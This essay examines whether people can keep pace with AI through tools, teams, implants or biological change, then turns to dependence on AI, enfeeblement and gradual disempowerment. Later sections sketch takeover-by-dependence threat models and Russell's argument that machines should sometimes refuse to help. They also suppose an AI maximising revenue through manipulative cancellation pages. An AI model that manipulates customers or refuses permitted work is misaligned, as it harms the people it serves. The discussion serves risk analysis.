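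A person's contribution need not be a skill. An amateur who composes songs with an AI system contributes her taste, and someone else using the system would end up with different songs. This suggests running the test by replacing the user with someone who neither knows nor cares about the job, then checking whether the result gets worse by the standards of the person who wanted it.

People can try to pass this test in four ways. They can use AI as a tool and make every important decision themselves. They can work in a team with AI, where both assess the same case and somebody has to settle disagreements. They can connect AI to their brains with implanted electrodes. Or they can change their own bodies or genes to become more capable at whatever they do.

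### Symbiosis as a passing phase

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, compared the partnership he hoped for to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. In 1957 he tracked his working hours and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting six experiments to a common measure, then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. If a computer had done that 85% instantly, he could have done nearly seven times as much of the rest. He was his own only subject and admitted that the sample was inadequate, but for anyone, the share of the work that only the person can do limits how much a tool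 can enhance their abilities.

Licklider contrasted symbiosis with systems that engineers had meant to automate fully, in which people stayed on to do whatever had proved too hard to automate. Bainbridge's plant operators were in this position. They added something the machine lacked, but the arrangement did not make them more capable, so it was not enhancement.

Licklider called symbiosis "probably not the ultimate paradigm" and conceded that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would do little militarily useful thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider thought this left five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he said the fifteen might be ten or 500. Symbiosis has already lasted several times longer than fifteen years, and in many occupations it has only just begun.

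The engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, was more optimistic, because he thought intelligence was rarely what limited people. He thought effectiveness also depended on artifacts, language, methods of working and training, and that improving one of these would lead to improvements in the others. He imagined an architect designing a house on a screen with the help of a computer called the "clerk". The architect chooses the excavation, walls and rooms. The clerk draws each view he asks for and calculates that glare from one window will dazzle drivers between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

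Engelbart's architect passes the test easily, because the clerk alone would not have produced a house. An AI system can now propose layouts too, so today's architect has to add something else, such as knowing which layout would suit the family that will live there. Engelbart also counted training as part of the system. Chatbot users need hardly any, so they can get better results for years without learning anything, or while losing skills they already had.

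### The extended mind

The test assumes a line between the person and the AI. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that the skull is not that line. Its first example is the computer game Tetris, in which players rotate falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the mind and about 300 on the screen, including 200 to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits. A player could instead have a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. If the implant's rotation is part of her thinking, the button's rotation seems to be too. The only apparent difference is that the button's rotation happens outside her head, and whether that matters is the point in dispute.

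Their other example concerns beliefs. Inga wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, finds the address in the notebook he always carries and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga did before she searched her memory, because the notebook entry does for him what a memory does for her. They argue that this is so even though someone could steal the notebook, since a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. Nor does it matter that looking things up is slow, since a woman whose memory was poorly connected to the rest of her brain would still have beliefs, as long as she could retrieve them without a struggle.

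A reader can accept the Tetris argument and reject the one about Otto. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates the claim that outside devices can take part in a person's thinking from the claim that particular beliefs can lie outside the person's brain, which she considers more contentious. Clark and Chalmers restrict the claim about beliefs with four conditions: Otto consults the notebook constantly, can get at it easily, automatically accepts what he finds there, and consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down. They are unsure whether the last condition is necessary.

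A man might let an AI system make most of his judgements, such as which job to take, how to vote and whether his brother's apology was sincere. He asks it about everything, it is always available, and he accepts its answers without thinking, so he meets the first three conditions at least as well as Otto does. He fails only the fourth, since each judgement is new to him. If that condition is optional, the judgements are his own, and the less he questions the AI, the more clearly they are his.

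This result seems wrong, which suggests that judgements need the fourth condition even if memories can do without it. Otto's notebook gives him back what he once decided to write down, whereas the man's AI gives him conclusions he has never reached. A stranger with the same AI and the same facts would get much the same answers. An AI that had learned the man's values over many years would complicate this, because those values would then help shape the answers. But they would be the values he had while he still made judgements for the AI to learn from.

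Clark and Chalmers's argument also implies that whoever can edit Otto's notebook can edit his beliefs. By the same reasoning, a company that updates its model while the man sleeps changes his judgement. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person, and *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* applies their thesis to devices that act on the brain.

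Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) take the idea further in *AI as Part of Self*. They think AI is changing from a tool to a social partner and then to part of the user's self. They conclude that constraining the AI from outside cannot make it safe, and that designers should instead build the pair so that the person and the AI keep each other in check, which they call co-regulation. The man is an example of the delegation without structure that they fear. Because the AI always offers an explanation, he feels that he understands, although he can no longer check whether the explanation is right. They want AI systems to reveal their sources, signal uncertainty and prompt users to verify answers when the stakes are high.

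Gutoreva and colleagues consider the objection that AI has no real intentions and so cannot be a partner, and reply that what matters is how the interaction changes people. They answer the objection that people and AI adapt at very different speeds by noting that people often cooperate well in unequal relationships. They also reject the view that established methods of supervising automation are enough, because these methods break down once the tool changes how its supervisor thinks. But this reply also counts against co-regulation, since a person whose thinking the AI has changed is in a poor position to keep it in check. They acknowledge that nobody has directly validated the framework and that terms such as co-regulation still lack measures. Calling the AI part of himself might even make things worse for the man, because checking it would feel like doubting himself.

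### When a person and an AI do better together

Experiments on human-AI teams avoid the problem of deciding where the person ends by measuring the person, the AI and the pair separately. In the best-known summary, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone by 0.23. Pairs beat the person by 0.46 where the person was better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better.

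Two of the tasks they describe used the same interface, the same pool of participants and AI of the same accuracy.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, the person made the final decision. They suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when they shouldn't. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference, which weakens the case for the remedies that Gutoreva and colleagues propose. Human-AI pairs did somewhat better at creating things, such as texts or images, than at choosing between options. This difference was statistically significant, but the pairs' average gain on creative tasks was not.

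These figures are dated because, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out, the experiments predate frontier language models and mostly tested systems that sort cases into categories. Newer results are mixed. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who could revise a language model's stock orders scored about 10% higher than the better of the person and the model working separately. All of them started from the recommendation of a conventional optimisation program, and the experiment used only three sequences of customer demand, so the gain might not carry over to other shops.

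Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, examined seven medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. In three studies, the clinicians and AI together did better than either alone, and in all three the clinicians alone were slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians alone, and the two together did worse than the AI.

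Their explanation starts from the cases in which the clinician and the AI disagree. If the pair always accepts an answer they agree on, it can beat the AI only by overruling it. Each time the clinician keeps her own answer in a disagreement, she either corrects an AI error or replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. The pair beats the AI if she does the first more often than the second. Likewise, it beats the clinician if the AI's advice leads her to correct more mistakes than it leads her to make.

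Campagner and colleagues describe the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it. Their own counts suggest that most of the damage came instead from clinicians who kept their own wrong answers when the AI was right. Across the four studies, these clinicians kept their answer in 66% of cases, while clinicians who had been right when the AI was wrong gave way in only 14%. Those who kept wrong answers may have already committed themselves to a diagnosis. Some of the studies also used a simulated AI, which may have been easier to ignore.

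A person can add less as the AI improves. Suppose a doctor is right in 80% of cases and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The last column shows how much more likely she must be to keep her answer when she is right than when she is wrong for the pair to do as well as the AI alone.

| AI accuracy | Only the doctor is right | Only the AI is right | Times likelier to keep a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
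| 80% | 16% | 16% | 1 |
| 90% | 8% | 18% | 2.3 |
| 95% | 4% | 19% | 4.8 |
| 99% | 0.8% | 19.8% | 25 |

In the four failed studies, the clinicians kept 86% of their right answers and 66% of their wrong ones, so they were only 1.3 times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one. At that ratio, the doctor in the table could help an AI that was up to about 84% accurate. With a more accurate AI, she would do better not to intervene. The second column shows the most that a perfect judge of disagreements could add. When the AI is 99% accurate, that is less than one case in a hundred, though among a million patients it would still be 8,000 people.

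Shared mistakes reduce the gain further. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) prove for a simple statistical model that once two team members' errors overlap too much, no rule for combining their answers and confidence can beat the better member alone. If the doctor and the AI are each right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the doctor is right and the AI wrong in 8% of cases, half the share in the table. An AI trained on doctors' diagnoses may well repeat their mistakes.

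The proof does not cover conversations that lead to a new answer. In one of the successful studies, on spinal X-rays, the clinician and the AI both started out wrong 14 times, and the final decision was right in 10 of those cases. They also both started out right and finished wrong 16 times out of 177.

Whether people will still have something to add as AI improves depends on the source of their difference from the AI. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) lists differences in information, objectives, models of the world and ability to produce an output. A doctor's information advantage may not last, since a hospital can give the AI the patient's records and a microphone in the consulting room. A difference in objectives should last longer. For example, a patient is the authority on whether she would rather live six months at home or nine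 in hospital, because even if an AI system might predict her answer very well, the prediction is correct only if it agrees with her.

### What happened in chess

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were far weaker players than the grandmasters, but they were good at running the programs. For example, they knew when to make a program analyze a position more deeply and which program to rely on when the programs recommended different moves.

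Chess programs, known as engines, kept improving. A player who overrules a modern engine because a move looks wrong is nearly always mistaken, which is consistent with the last row of the table. Correspondence chess allows engines, and almost all top-level games now end in draws. This does not quite prove that people add nothing, because good play from both sides probably leads to a draw anyway, so extra skill would not affect the results. A person with an engine clearly beat an engine alone for perhaps ten or fifteen years, and no single event marked the end of that period.

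Chess may be an unusually bad case for people because the rules never change, a computer can play millions of games against itself, and every player has the same aim. A player cannot contribute an objective as the patient can, since engines are already built to win.

### Connecting to the brain

Perhaps people contribute less than they could because they exchange information with computers slowly. Licklider called people "narrow-band devices", and Engelbart observed that everything a person does to the world passes through her limited motor channels. An implant that reads the brain directly might speed up the exchange.

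So far, brain implants have given people with paralysis back some of the abilities they had lost, but a healthy person would have gained nothing from the devices described here. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University reported that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly had produced 62 words a minute by attempting to speak, with about one word in four wrong. In 2024, a team at the University of California, Davis, reached over 97% accuracy with another patient, at about 32 words a minute. Ordinary conversation runs at around 150 words a minute. English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, so 62 words a minute is about 6 bits a second and conversation about 15. Neuralink said in 2024 that its first volunteer had controlled a cursor at 8 bits a second, a little below what its own engineers managed with a mouse.

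Trials are also slow. Researchers began long-term trials of brain implants in people with paralysis in about 2004, and only a few dozen people received them over the next twenty years. Companies have since sped up the work, but each recipient still needs brain surgery and years of monitoring, and the risks are hard to justify for someone who can type.

The usual objection to a faster connection is that thought is the bottleneck. An AI system can write in a minute a report that takes an hour to read properly, and a reader's eyes already deliver the words faster than she can understand them. The best reply is that some thinking consists of many quick exchanges, where a faster connection would help a great deal. In the Tetris example, selecting the button took 200 of the 300 milliseconds, so an implant that removed this step would make the player three times as fast. That is a good reason to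 expect gains in steering a robot arm or searching through images, but a much weaker reason to expect them when an AI agent works alone for a week and a person then has to judge the result.

An implant might also do some of the thinking, like the imaginary one that turns the shapes. But if it makes the judgements, its owner contributes no more than the man with the AI in his ear.

### Changing the body

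Biological enhancement avoids this problem because a person can use any gain in memory or judgement with or without AI. But the gains are small and slow. Stimulants mostly help tired people. Thousands of genetic variants each influence intelligence very slightly, so there is no single gene to edit. Choosing among a couple's embryos with present methods would raise a child's expected IQ by a few points at most.

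A child born from such a choice would also take about twenty years to start work. The length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, has recently doubled every few months. Even if that slowed to once every two years, it would double ten times while the child grew up, an increase of about a thousandfold. AI might speed up the research, but it cannot do much to shorten a childhood. Better health and memory would be worth having for their own sake and would help people supervise AI a little better, but would not let them keep up with it.

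Whole-brain emulation, a computer program that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think as she does, would be fast enough because it would run on the same chips as AI. It is a long way off. Scientists finished mapping the connections of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, but that brain has only about 140,000 neurons, compared with some 86 billion in a human brain. Emulation is also a hard case for the test. If the program thinks as she does, it adds whatever she would have added, and her way of thinking could keep pace with AI. But the woman herself is no more capable than before, and if she is still alive she may regard the program as a rival. People who think the right pattern of thought is enough to make someone the same person will say she has been enhanced, while others will say she has been copied. Copies would also be cheap to run, so Restrepo's ceiling on wages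 would apply to them too.

### Unequal access and pressure

Millions of people can start using a new chatbot in the same week, and the poorest of them often get a version close to the best. Implants and embryo selection, by contrast, require surgeons, clinics and a lot of money, and parents could pass a genetic advantage on to their grandchildren. But cheap access to AI does not guarantee equal benefit. Gutoreva and colleagues warn that people who know little about AI, or who cannot contest its decisions, may end up more dependent on it than others. The difference found in the team experiments also makes the benefits unequal, because people who can tell when the AI is wrong gain from working with it, while those who cannot may make the results worse.

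People may also feel forced to enhance themselves. Suppose a brain implant let court interpreters work 20% faster. The first to get one would win contracts from the rest, who would have good reason to get one too. Once everyone had the implant, the courts would have quicker interpreting, but no interpreter would be ahead of the others and all would have had brain surgery. Each consented, yet most might have preferred that nobody did it. A law against asking job applicants about implants would do little to prevent this, because an employer can see who is faster.

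Sport deals with similar pressure by banning performance-enhancing drugs. It can do this because spectators care how athletes achieve a result, and slower races do no harm. A patient who needs an operation cares mainly about the outcome, so it would be hard to defend a hospital's ban on an enhancement that made its surgeons safer. For this kind of work, it would be more reasonable to require that enhancements be safe, reversible and paid for by employers.

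Dependence on an implant is harder to reverse than dependence on a subscription. In 2020 the American company Second Sight, which made retinal implants that gave some blind people a limited form of vision, ran short of money and laid off most of its staff. About 350 people around the world had the implants and could no longer count on anyone to repair them.

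## Heavy dependence on AI

The people with Second Sight's implants depended on one company, but other engineers could have learned to repair the devices if someone had paid them. People could eventually depend on AI for jobs that no person could learn in time. Most dependence is much less severe, but people often use the word for habits and inconveniences as well as threats to life.

### Use, reliance, dependence and enfeeblement

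A person uses a tool if she employs it at all, even if she would lose little by giving it up. She relies on it if her plans assume it will work, so that a sudden failure would leave her unprepared. She depends on it heavily if giving it up would be unacceptable even with plenty of time to prepare. Enfeeblement is the extreme form of heavy dependence and affects a whole society.

Reliance and dependence don't always go together. A commuter who agrees to a nine o'clock meeting relies on the 7:40 train, but she doesn't depend on it, because she could drive if the line closed permanently. A farmer without irrigation depends on rain but can't safely rely on it, because it may not come when his crops need it.

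| | Could its users do without it? | Who can repair or replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Spectacles | Not if their eyesight is very poor | Any optician |
| Pacemaker | Some would faint, others would die | A few manufacturers and specialist doctors |
| Food supply | Almost nobody in a city could | Millions of people, each for a small part |
| Satellite navigation | Most drivers could, many networks could not | A handful of governments |

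Someone with very poor eyesight depends heavily on glasses, and this does him no harm. He doesn't depend on any particular pair or optician, because another optician could replace his glasses within days. Doctors understand pacemakers about as well as opticians understand lenses, but a patient whose heart barely beats without a pacemaker is in a weaker position, because replacing it requires an operation and she has few companies to choose from.

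A city's food supply works even though nobody understands the whole of it, because somebody understands each part and the parts are loosely connected. If a shop's wholesaler goes bankrupt, the shop can buy from another. A society can also depend heavily on a system that most of its users think of as a convenience, such as satellite navigation. A driver who loses the signal can read road signs, so she merely relies on it. But phone networks also use the satellites' clocks to keep their equipment in step, and ships and ambulances use the signals to find their position. The consultancy London Economics estimated in 2017 that losing the signals for five days would cost Britain about £5.2 billion.

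How often people use AI is a poor guide to whether they depend on it. Sharma and colleagues did not count people as dependent for consulting Claude at length, in many areas of life, or in preference to other resources, as long as they still functioned independently and the other resources still worked. The young adults interviewed for *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) had a broader idea of dependence, which included habitual use, efficiency and delegation. Some were distressed when chatbots were unavailable, and one described being "not able to initiate projects without brainstorming with AI". Distress alone doesn't show that a person can't manage, and nobody checked whether their abilities had declined. But they also reported losing confidence, and someone no longer confident enough to start without AI may be unable to use an available alternative.

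### If no person understood the system

A pacemaker patient can't explain how her device works, but her cardiologist can, and if she doubts him she can ask another. If no person understood the device, any repair would have to come from an AI system, which might share the fault. A second opinion would come from another AI system, and if the two disagreed, people could judge between them only by waiting to see what happened. An unhappy customer also couldn't turn to a rival company whose engineers knew how to build something better, because there would be no such engineers.

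People don't need to understand everything they depend on. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and nobody knew how it relieved pain until John Vane worked out the mechanism in 1971. Before then, chemists could still make it, doctors could test it on patients, and anyone could stop taking it. Large AI models are similar today. Engineers often can't explain why a model gives a particular answer, but they know how to train another model, test it and switch it off. People would lose these protections if AI systems designed and tested their own successors without human engineers, and society could no longer stop using them without serious harm.

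### Russell's enfeeblement argument

Russell set out the argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). It doesn't require AI systems to disobey anyone. It has four steps:

1. Civilisation survives only because each generation teaches the next.
2. People go to this trouble mostly because they have to.
3. If machines know how to run everything, people no longer have to, so the teaching dwindles.
4. Once a generation has gone untaught, the chain is very hard to restart, because few or no people are left who could teach.

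People would then become, in Russell's phrase, "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". In an interview for 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he estimated that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, or roughly ten years each for 100 billion people. He argued that schools, grades and Nobel prizes reward learning mainly because societies have needed it, and that once the need disappears, learning might "decay very rapidly unless we take steps to avoid it".

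The claim that knowledge has to be taught is hard to dispute, since no child is born able to read. The claim about motives is less certain, because many people learn things they have no use for, and institutions can keep teaching a subject long after it has lost its practical value. European schools kept teaching Latin for generations after lawyers and scientists had stopped working in it. But most pupils never became fluent, and a country whose people understood its water supply that poorly would be in trouble. The example suggests that knowledge might decline slowly, which would leave time to respond if people noticed the decline.

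One objection to the fourth step is that a later generation could learn from surviving manuals. The United States tested this by accident when it wanted to refurbish nuclear warheads containing a material code-named Fogbank, which it had stopped making in about 1989. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records and that almost all the experienced staff had retired or left. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the material came out faulty. They eventually found that an impurity in one of the original ingredients had been essential and that modern cleaning removed it. The original makers could not have written this down, because they hadn't known it mattered. The engineers did eventually succeed, however. People with plenty of related knowledge can recover lost knowledge, so the case supports Russell only if a society loses many skills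 at once.

Another objection is that AI could do the teaching. It may be a better teacher than people, as results from the tutor at Harvard suggest, and that would make learning cheaper. But it would not give anyone a reason to spend ten years becoming an engineer nobody needs. An AI teacher also can't help in an emergency where AI has stopped working, unless people keep a separate copy that runs on their own equipment.

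Finally, hobbyists keep some old skills alive, such as running steam railways and making flint tools, and with more free time there might be many more hobbyists. But they choose skills they enjoy, and few would choose to practise restarting a national power grid. It would also be difficult for them, because teams learn that skill on expensive equipment. Governments and companies would therefore have to decide whether to pay people to maintain the dull and costly skills.

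The philosopher Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, objects that Russell has misidentified what is most at risk. Rousse thinks people could lose their capacity to care, meaning the skills by which things come to matter to them. These include being struck by something unexpected, putting a vague concern into words, committing to a project without guarantees, and making and keeping promises to one another. If an AI system always drafts the message and recommends the best option, people get less practice at all of these. Rousse offers no measurements, so the claim is a conjecture. If it is right, Russell's fourth step is worse, because a society that had lost the knowledge but still cared could at least try to recover it.

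Russell's remedy is partly cultural and partly technical. He told 80,000 Hours that a properly designed machine would sometimes refuse to help, as a parent eventually refuses to tie a child's shoelaces. But in *If We Succeed* (2022), he wrote that since exertion is tiring, people may build systems that are "just a little more helpful than they would otherwise wish to be". Competition for customers would make this more likely, because more helpful systems will probably sell better.

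*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) recommends agreed measures of attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and interpersonal skills, so that people notice a decline in time. It also recommends tracking these abilities because a weakened society might mismanage the dangerous technologies it had inherited. These tests would detect a general decline, but a country could have excellent scores and still have nobody who can run a sewage works, so it would also need to count the people who can do specific jobs.

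### How dependence locks in

A society could become dependent on AI without anyone making an unreasonable decision. Suppose a water company has ten departments, and each would save £1 million a year by handing its work to AI systems from the same supplier. The supplier fails badly about once every ten years. If only one department has switched, the others lend it staff, and the failure costs £1 million. As more departments switch, more need help and fewer can give it. Suppose the cost therefore grows with the square of the number of departments that have switched, reaching £100 million when all ten have.

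| Departments switched | Saving per year | Average cost of failures per year | Net gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1m | £0.1m | £0.9m |
| 5 | £5m | £2.5m | £2.5m |
| 8 | £8m | £6.4m | £1.6m |
| 10 | £10m | £10m | £0 |

The company would do best if only five departments switched. But each manager compares the £1 million she would save with the £0.1 million a year that failures would cost if hers were the only department to switch. All ten therefore switch, and the company ends up no better off than before.

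A company that sees the mistake may not reverse it, because the cost of reversing it also rises. Going back to five departments would gain £2.5 million a year. If rehiring costs £2 million per department, the company spends £10 million and recovers it in four years. Ten years later the former staff have retired and the colleges have closed their courses, so rehiring might cost £10 million per department, and the company would need twenty years to recover the money. It would probably keep using AI in all ten departments, even though the AI systems had not improved. These numbers are invented, and if the supplier failed only once a century, all ten departments should switch. The right number depends on how often failures happen and how much worse they become when everything fails together.

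*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same process across society, in which each decision to rely on AI makes acting independently slightly harder. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) adds that AI may also make the world more complicated, so the job people would have to take back grows as their ability to do it shrinks. An organisation in this position may keep its legal authority and physical access to the off switch, but according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), it can still find it increasingly difficult to intervene because it has no workable alternative.

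The best-known account of such a drift comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quoted it at length from a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, considered Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. Kaczynski supposed that machines could do everything better than people. People would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until the decisions needed to keep society running were too complex for anyone to make. Turning the machines off "would amount to suicide" by then, even though nobody would have seized power or surrendered it.

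The passage shows that effective control could pass to machines without a revolt or a decision to hand it over. It doesn't show that this is likely, because Kaczynski assumes that machines are better at everything. He also writes as if people would have to turn off every machine at once, though they might replace one system at a time, and he doesn't consider that they might deliberately keep another way of doing things. Joy himself argued that a series of "small, individually sensible advances" can add up to great danger. He had in mind genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, and worried chiefly that their products could copy themselves, so his essay gives little independent evidence about dependence. When Joy took his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis meant to reassure him,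 but the water company also ends up with no staff because people get used to each change.

### Forster's Machine

E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), which Russell cites, depicts where growing dependence on machines might lead. People live alone in underground cells, and a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, music and conversation. The authorities abolish the respirators that let people visit the surface, and almost nobody objects, because hardly anyone still goes. The people who understood the whole Machine have died, and although they left full directions, each of their successors has mastered only a portion.

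Then small things go wrong. The music develops strange sighs and the bath water starts to smell. People complain at first, then get used to the faults. When the beds fail to appear, the committee in charge of repairs admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. The inhabitants of Sumatra are asked to learn how the central power station works, although it is in France. Finally the communications, the light and the air fail, and the city dies, though a few people survive on the surface.

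Forster's story shows how separate weaknesses can combine, though it isn't evidence that any of this will happen. Some of those weaknesses have real counterparts. In October 2021 Facebook accidentally disconnected itself from the internet for about six hours, and its engineers struggled to fix the fault because their repair tools ran on the same network. People also tolerate gradual decline in real institutions and cut back emergency equipment that nobody has used for years.

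Other parts of Forster's story are only imagined. His world has a single Machine with no rival suppliers, nobody inspects it, and no region can disconnect and keep functioning. Nobody today understands the whole food supply either, but it recovers from failures because its parts can work separately. For the same reason, a society that used AI for everything might be fairly safe if it ran many independent systems, and much less safe if those systems all came from one company or shared the same flaw.

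### Breakdown, withdrawal and attack

Real services have failed in ways that call for different protection. Late on 19 October 2025, two automated programs at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing to other companies, interfered with each other. This left an important database service in Virginia without an internet address, and the automation could not repair the error. Apps and websites around the world, including those of banks, stopped working. Engineers restored the address by hand in under three hours, but by then another system had built up a backlog, and Amazon had no established procedure for recovering from it. Full recovery took over 14 hours. Amazon then turned off the faulty automation worldwide until it could correct it. The outage was expensive, but it ended in less than a day because some people still understood the system well enough to improvise.

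That sort of knowledge is little use when a supplier withdraws its service. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the company. Nayara had nothing to repair. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara had gone to court. A customer's main protection is being able to switch suppliers or run the software itself. A customer that can do neither also has to accept higher prices or changes to the product. Switching may be harder with AI than with email, since staff can learn a new email program in a morning, while an AI system that has run a department for ten years may contain knowledge that exists nowhere else.

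A deliberate attack, unlike an accidental fault, can be timed for the worst moment. In September 2025, criminals used ransomware against check-in software that Collins Aerospace supplied to several European airports, including Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin. Staff checked in passengers by hand, but Brussels still had to cancel about half of its departures the following Monday. An attacker might also leave an AI system running and secretly corrupt its decisions. That would be much harder to detect than an outage, because someone would have to know what good decisions look like.

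A second AI supplier offers less protection if both suppliers rely on the same third company. On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made the rival chatbots ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users at the same time. Cloudflare's engineers at first mistook the fault for an attack. An organisation may likewise not know the cause of an outage for some hours, so a fallback that works whatever the cause is especially valuable.

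### Whether to keep people who can take over

People who can do the work without AI are one such fallback. They let an organisation keep going during a breakdown and refuse a supplier's terms. They also make it easier to switch off an AI system that is behaving badly, because less is lost by doing so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends retaining human expertise for this reason, together with independent fallback systems and tested procedures for switching over.

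But people are expensive, and for many jobs a second AI system from a truly independent supplier would do better work at a lower price. People who rarely practise may also fail when they are needed. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The two co-pilots at the controls, who had no training in flying by hand at that height, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

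Some work might also grow beyond what people could take over. If AI controllers landed three times as many aircraft per hour as human controllers can manage, even well-trained people could not step in at a busy moment. To keep a human fallback, the airport would have to limit its traffic to what people could handle, or at least be able to reduce it safely before they took over. Giving up most of the extra flights would probably cost far more than the controllers' salaries, so an airport that wanted a fallback would need to plan for one before it expanded.

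We can roughly estimate the cost of a fallback in aviation. Suppose an airline with 5,000 pilots and 60 million passengers a year gives each pair of pilots an extra four hours of manual flying in a simulator every year. If the simulator and instructor cost $800 an hour, that is $1,600 per pilot. Adding $1,400 per pilot for a day off normal duties brings the total to $15 million a year, or 25 cents per passenger. If a crash costs $1 billion, the training pays for itself by preventing one about every 65 years. It is hard to see a good argument against spending this much.

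The cost of keeping pilots is very different once aircraft no longer need them. If two pilots together cost $600 per flying hour, keeping them on a two-hour flight with 150 passengers costs $8 per passenger, or $480 million a year for the airline. The pilots would also need more training because they would get less real practice. If the software were already safer than the pilots, passengers might reasonably prefer to save the $8, and an airline that kept its pilots would lose customers to one that did not.

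A cheaper option is to keep a tenth of the pilots and have them fly a tenth of the flights, which costs about 80 cents per passenger if spread across all passengers. In a long outage, 500 pilots could fly only the most urgent journeys, but they could also train others. If every pilot, including the new ones, trained two more every two years, the airline would have 4,500 pilots after four years. An airline with no pilots left would have nobody to do the training. A regulator would probably have to require every airline to take part, since each would save money by leaving the training to its rivals.

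## Marginalisation of people

A regulator can make airlines keep some of their pilots because a government backs it, and voters can remove that government. The government also needs voters between elections to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight in its army. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis concerns what would happen if the government stopped needing them.

People can delegate a great deal to AI and still change the rules, so dependence alone does not disempower them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost real influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to regain it. People who are permanently disempowered in this sense could still be numerous and rich.

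### Why societies serve their members

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, although nothing guarantees it. AI researchers call a system "aligned" if it does what people want, and Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to whole societies. Explicit alignment comes from things people do to steer a society, such as voting or choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment comes from the society's reliance on human work and thought.

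A dictator who cares nothing for his subjects still needs farmers healthy enough to bring in the harvest, clerks who can read, and soldiers who don't desert. His subjects therefore get some food and schooling, and he treats them with some restraint, even though they cannot vote. This implicit alignment of interests is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

If machines did the farming, office work and fighting, a dictator would have no practical reason to look after anyone. Explicit alignment, the influence people have through spending and voting, would weaken too. Consumers can steer an economy only if they have money, which most people get from wages. Votes matter only if officials carry out the results, and voters can judge officials only if they understand roughly what those officials are doing.

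Competition can marginalise people even if nobody wants it to. CBS News gives the example of a hammer manufacturer who has known his workers' families for years and doesn't want to dismiss them. When a rival buys robots, he has to do the same or close, because most customers want the cheapest hammer. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone, so the early stages may look like enhancement.

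Economies and governments also reward some behaviour that is bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. Suppose a gym makes much of its profit from members who forget to cancel. The employee who designs the cancellation page may be ashamed of it and make it a little easier to use than his manager would like, or he may talk to a journalist. An AI system told to maximise revenue might do neither.

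Finally, losing influence in one system makes it harder for people to keep influence in the others. Owners who grow rich from automation can pay for election campaigns, and the politicians they support can relax the rules on automation. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that, even if no AI system seeks power, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and possibly the ability to keep themselves alive.

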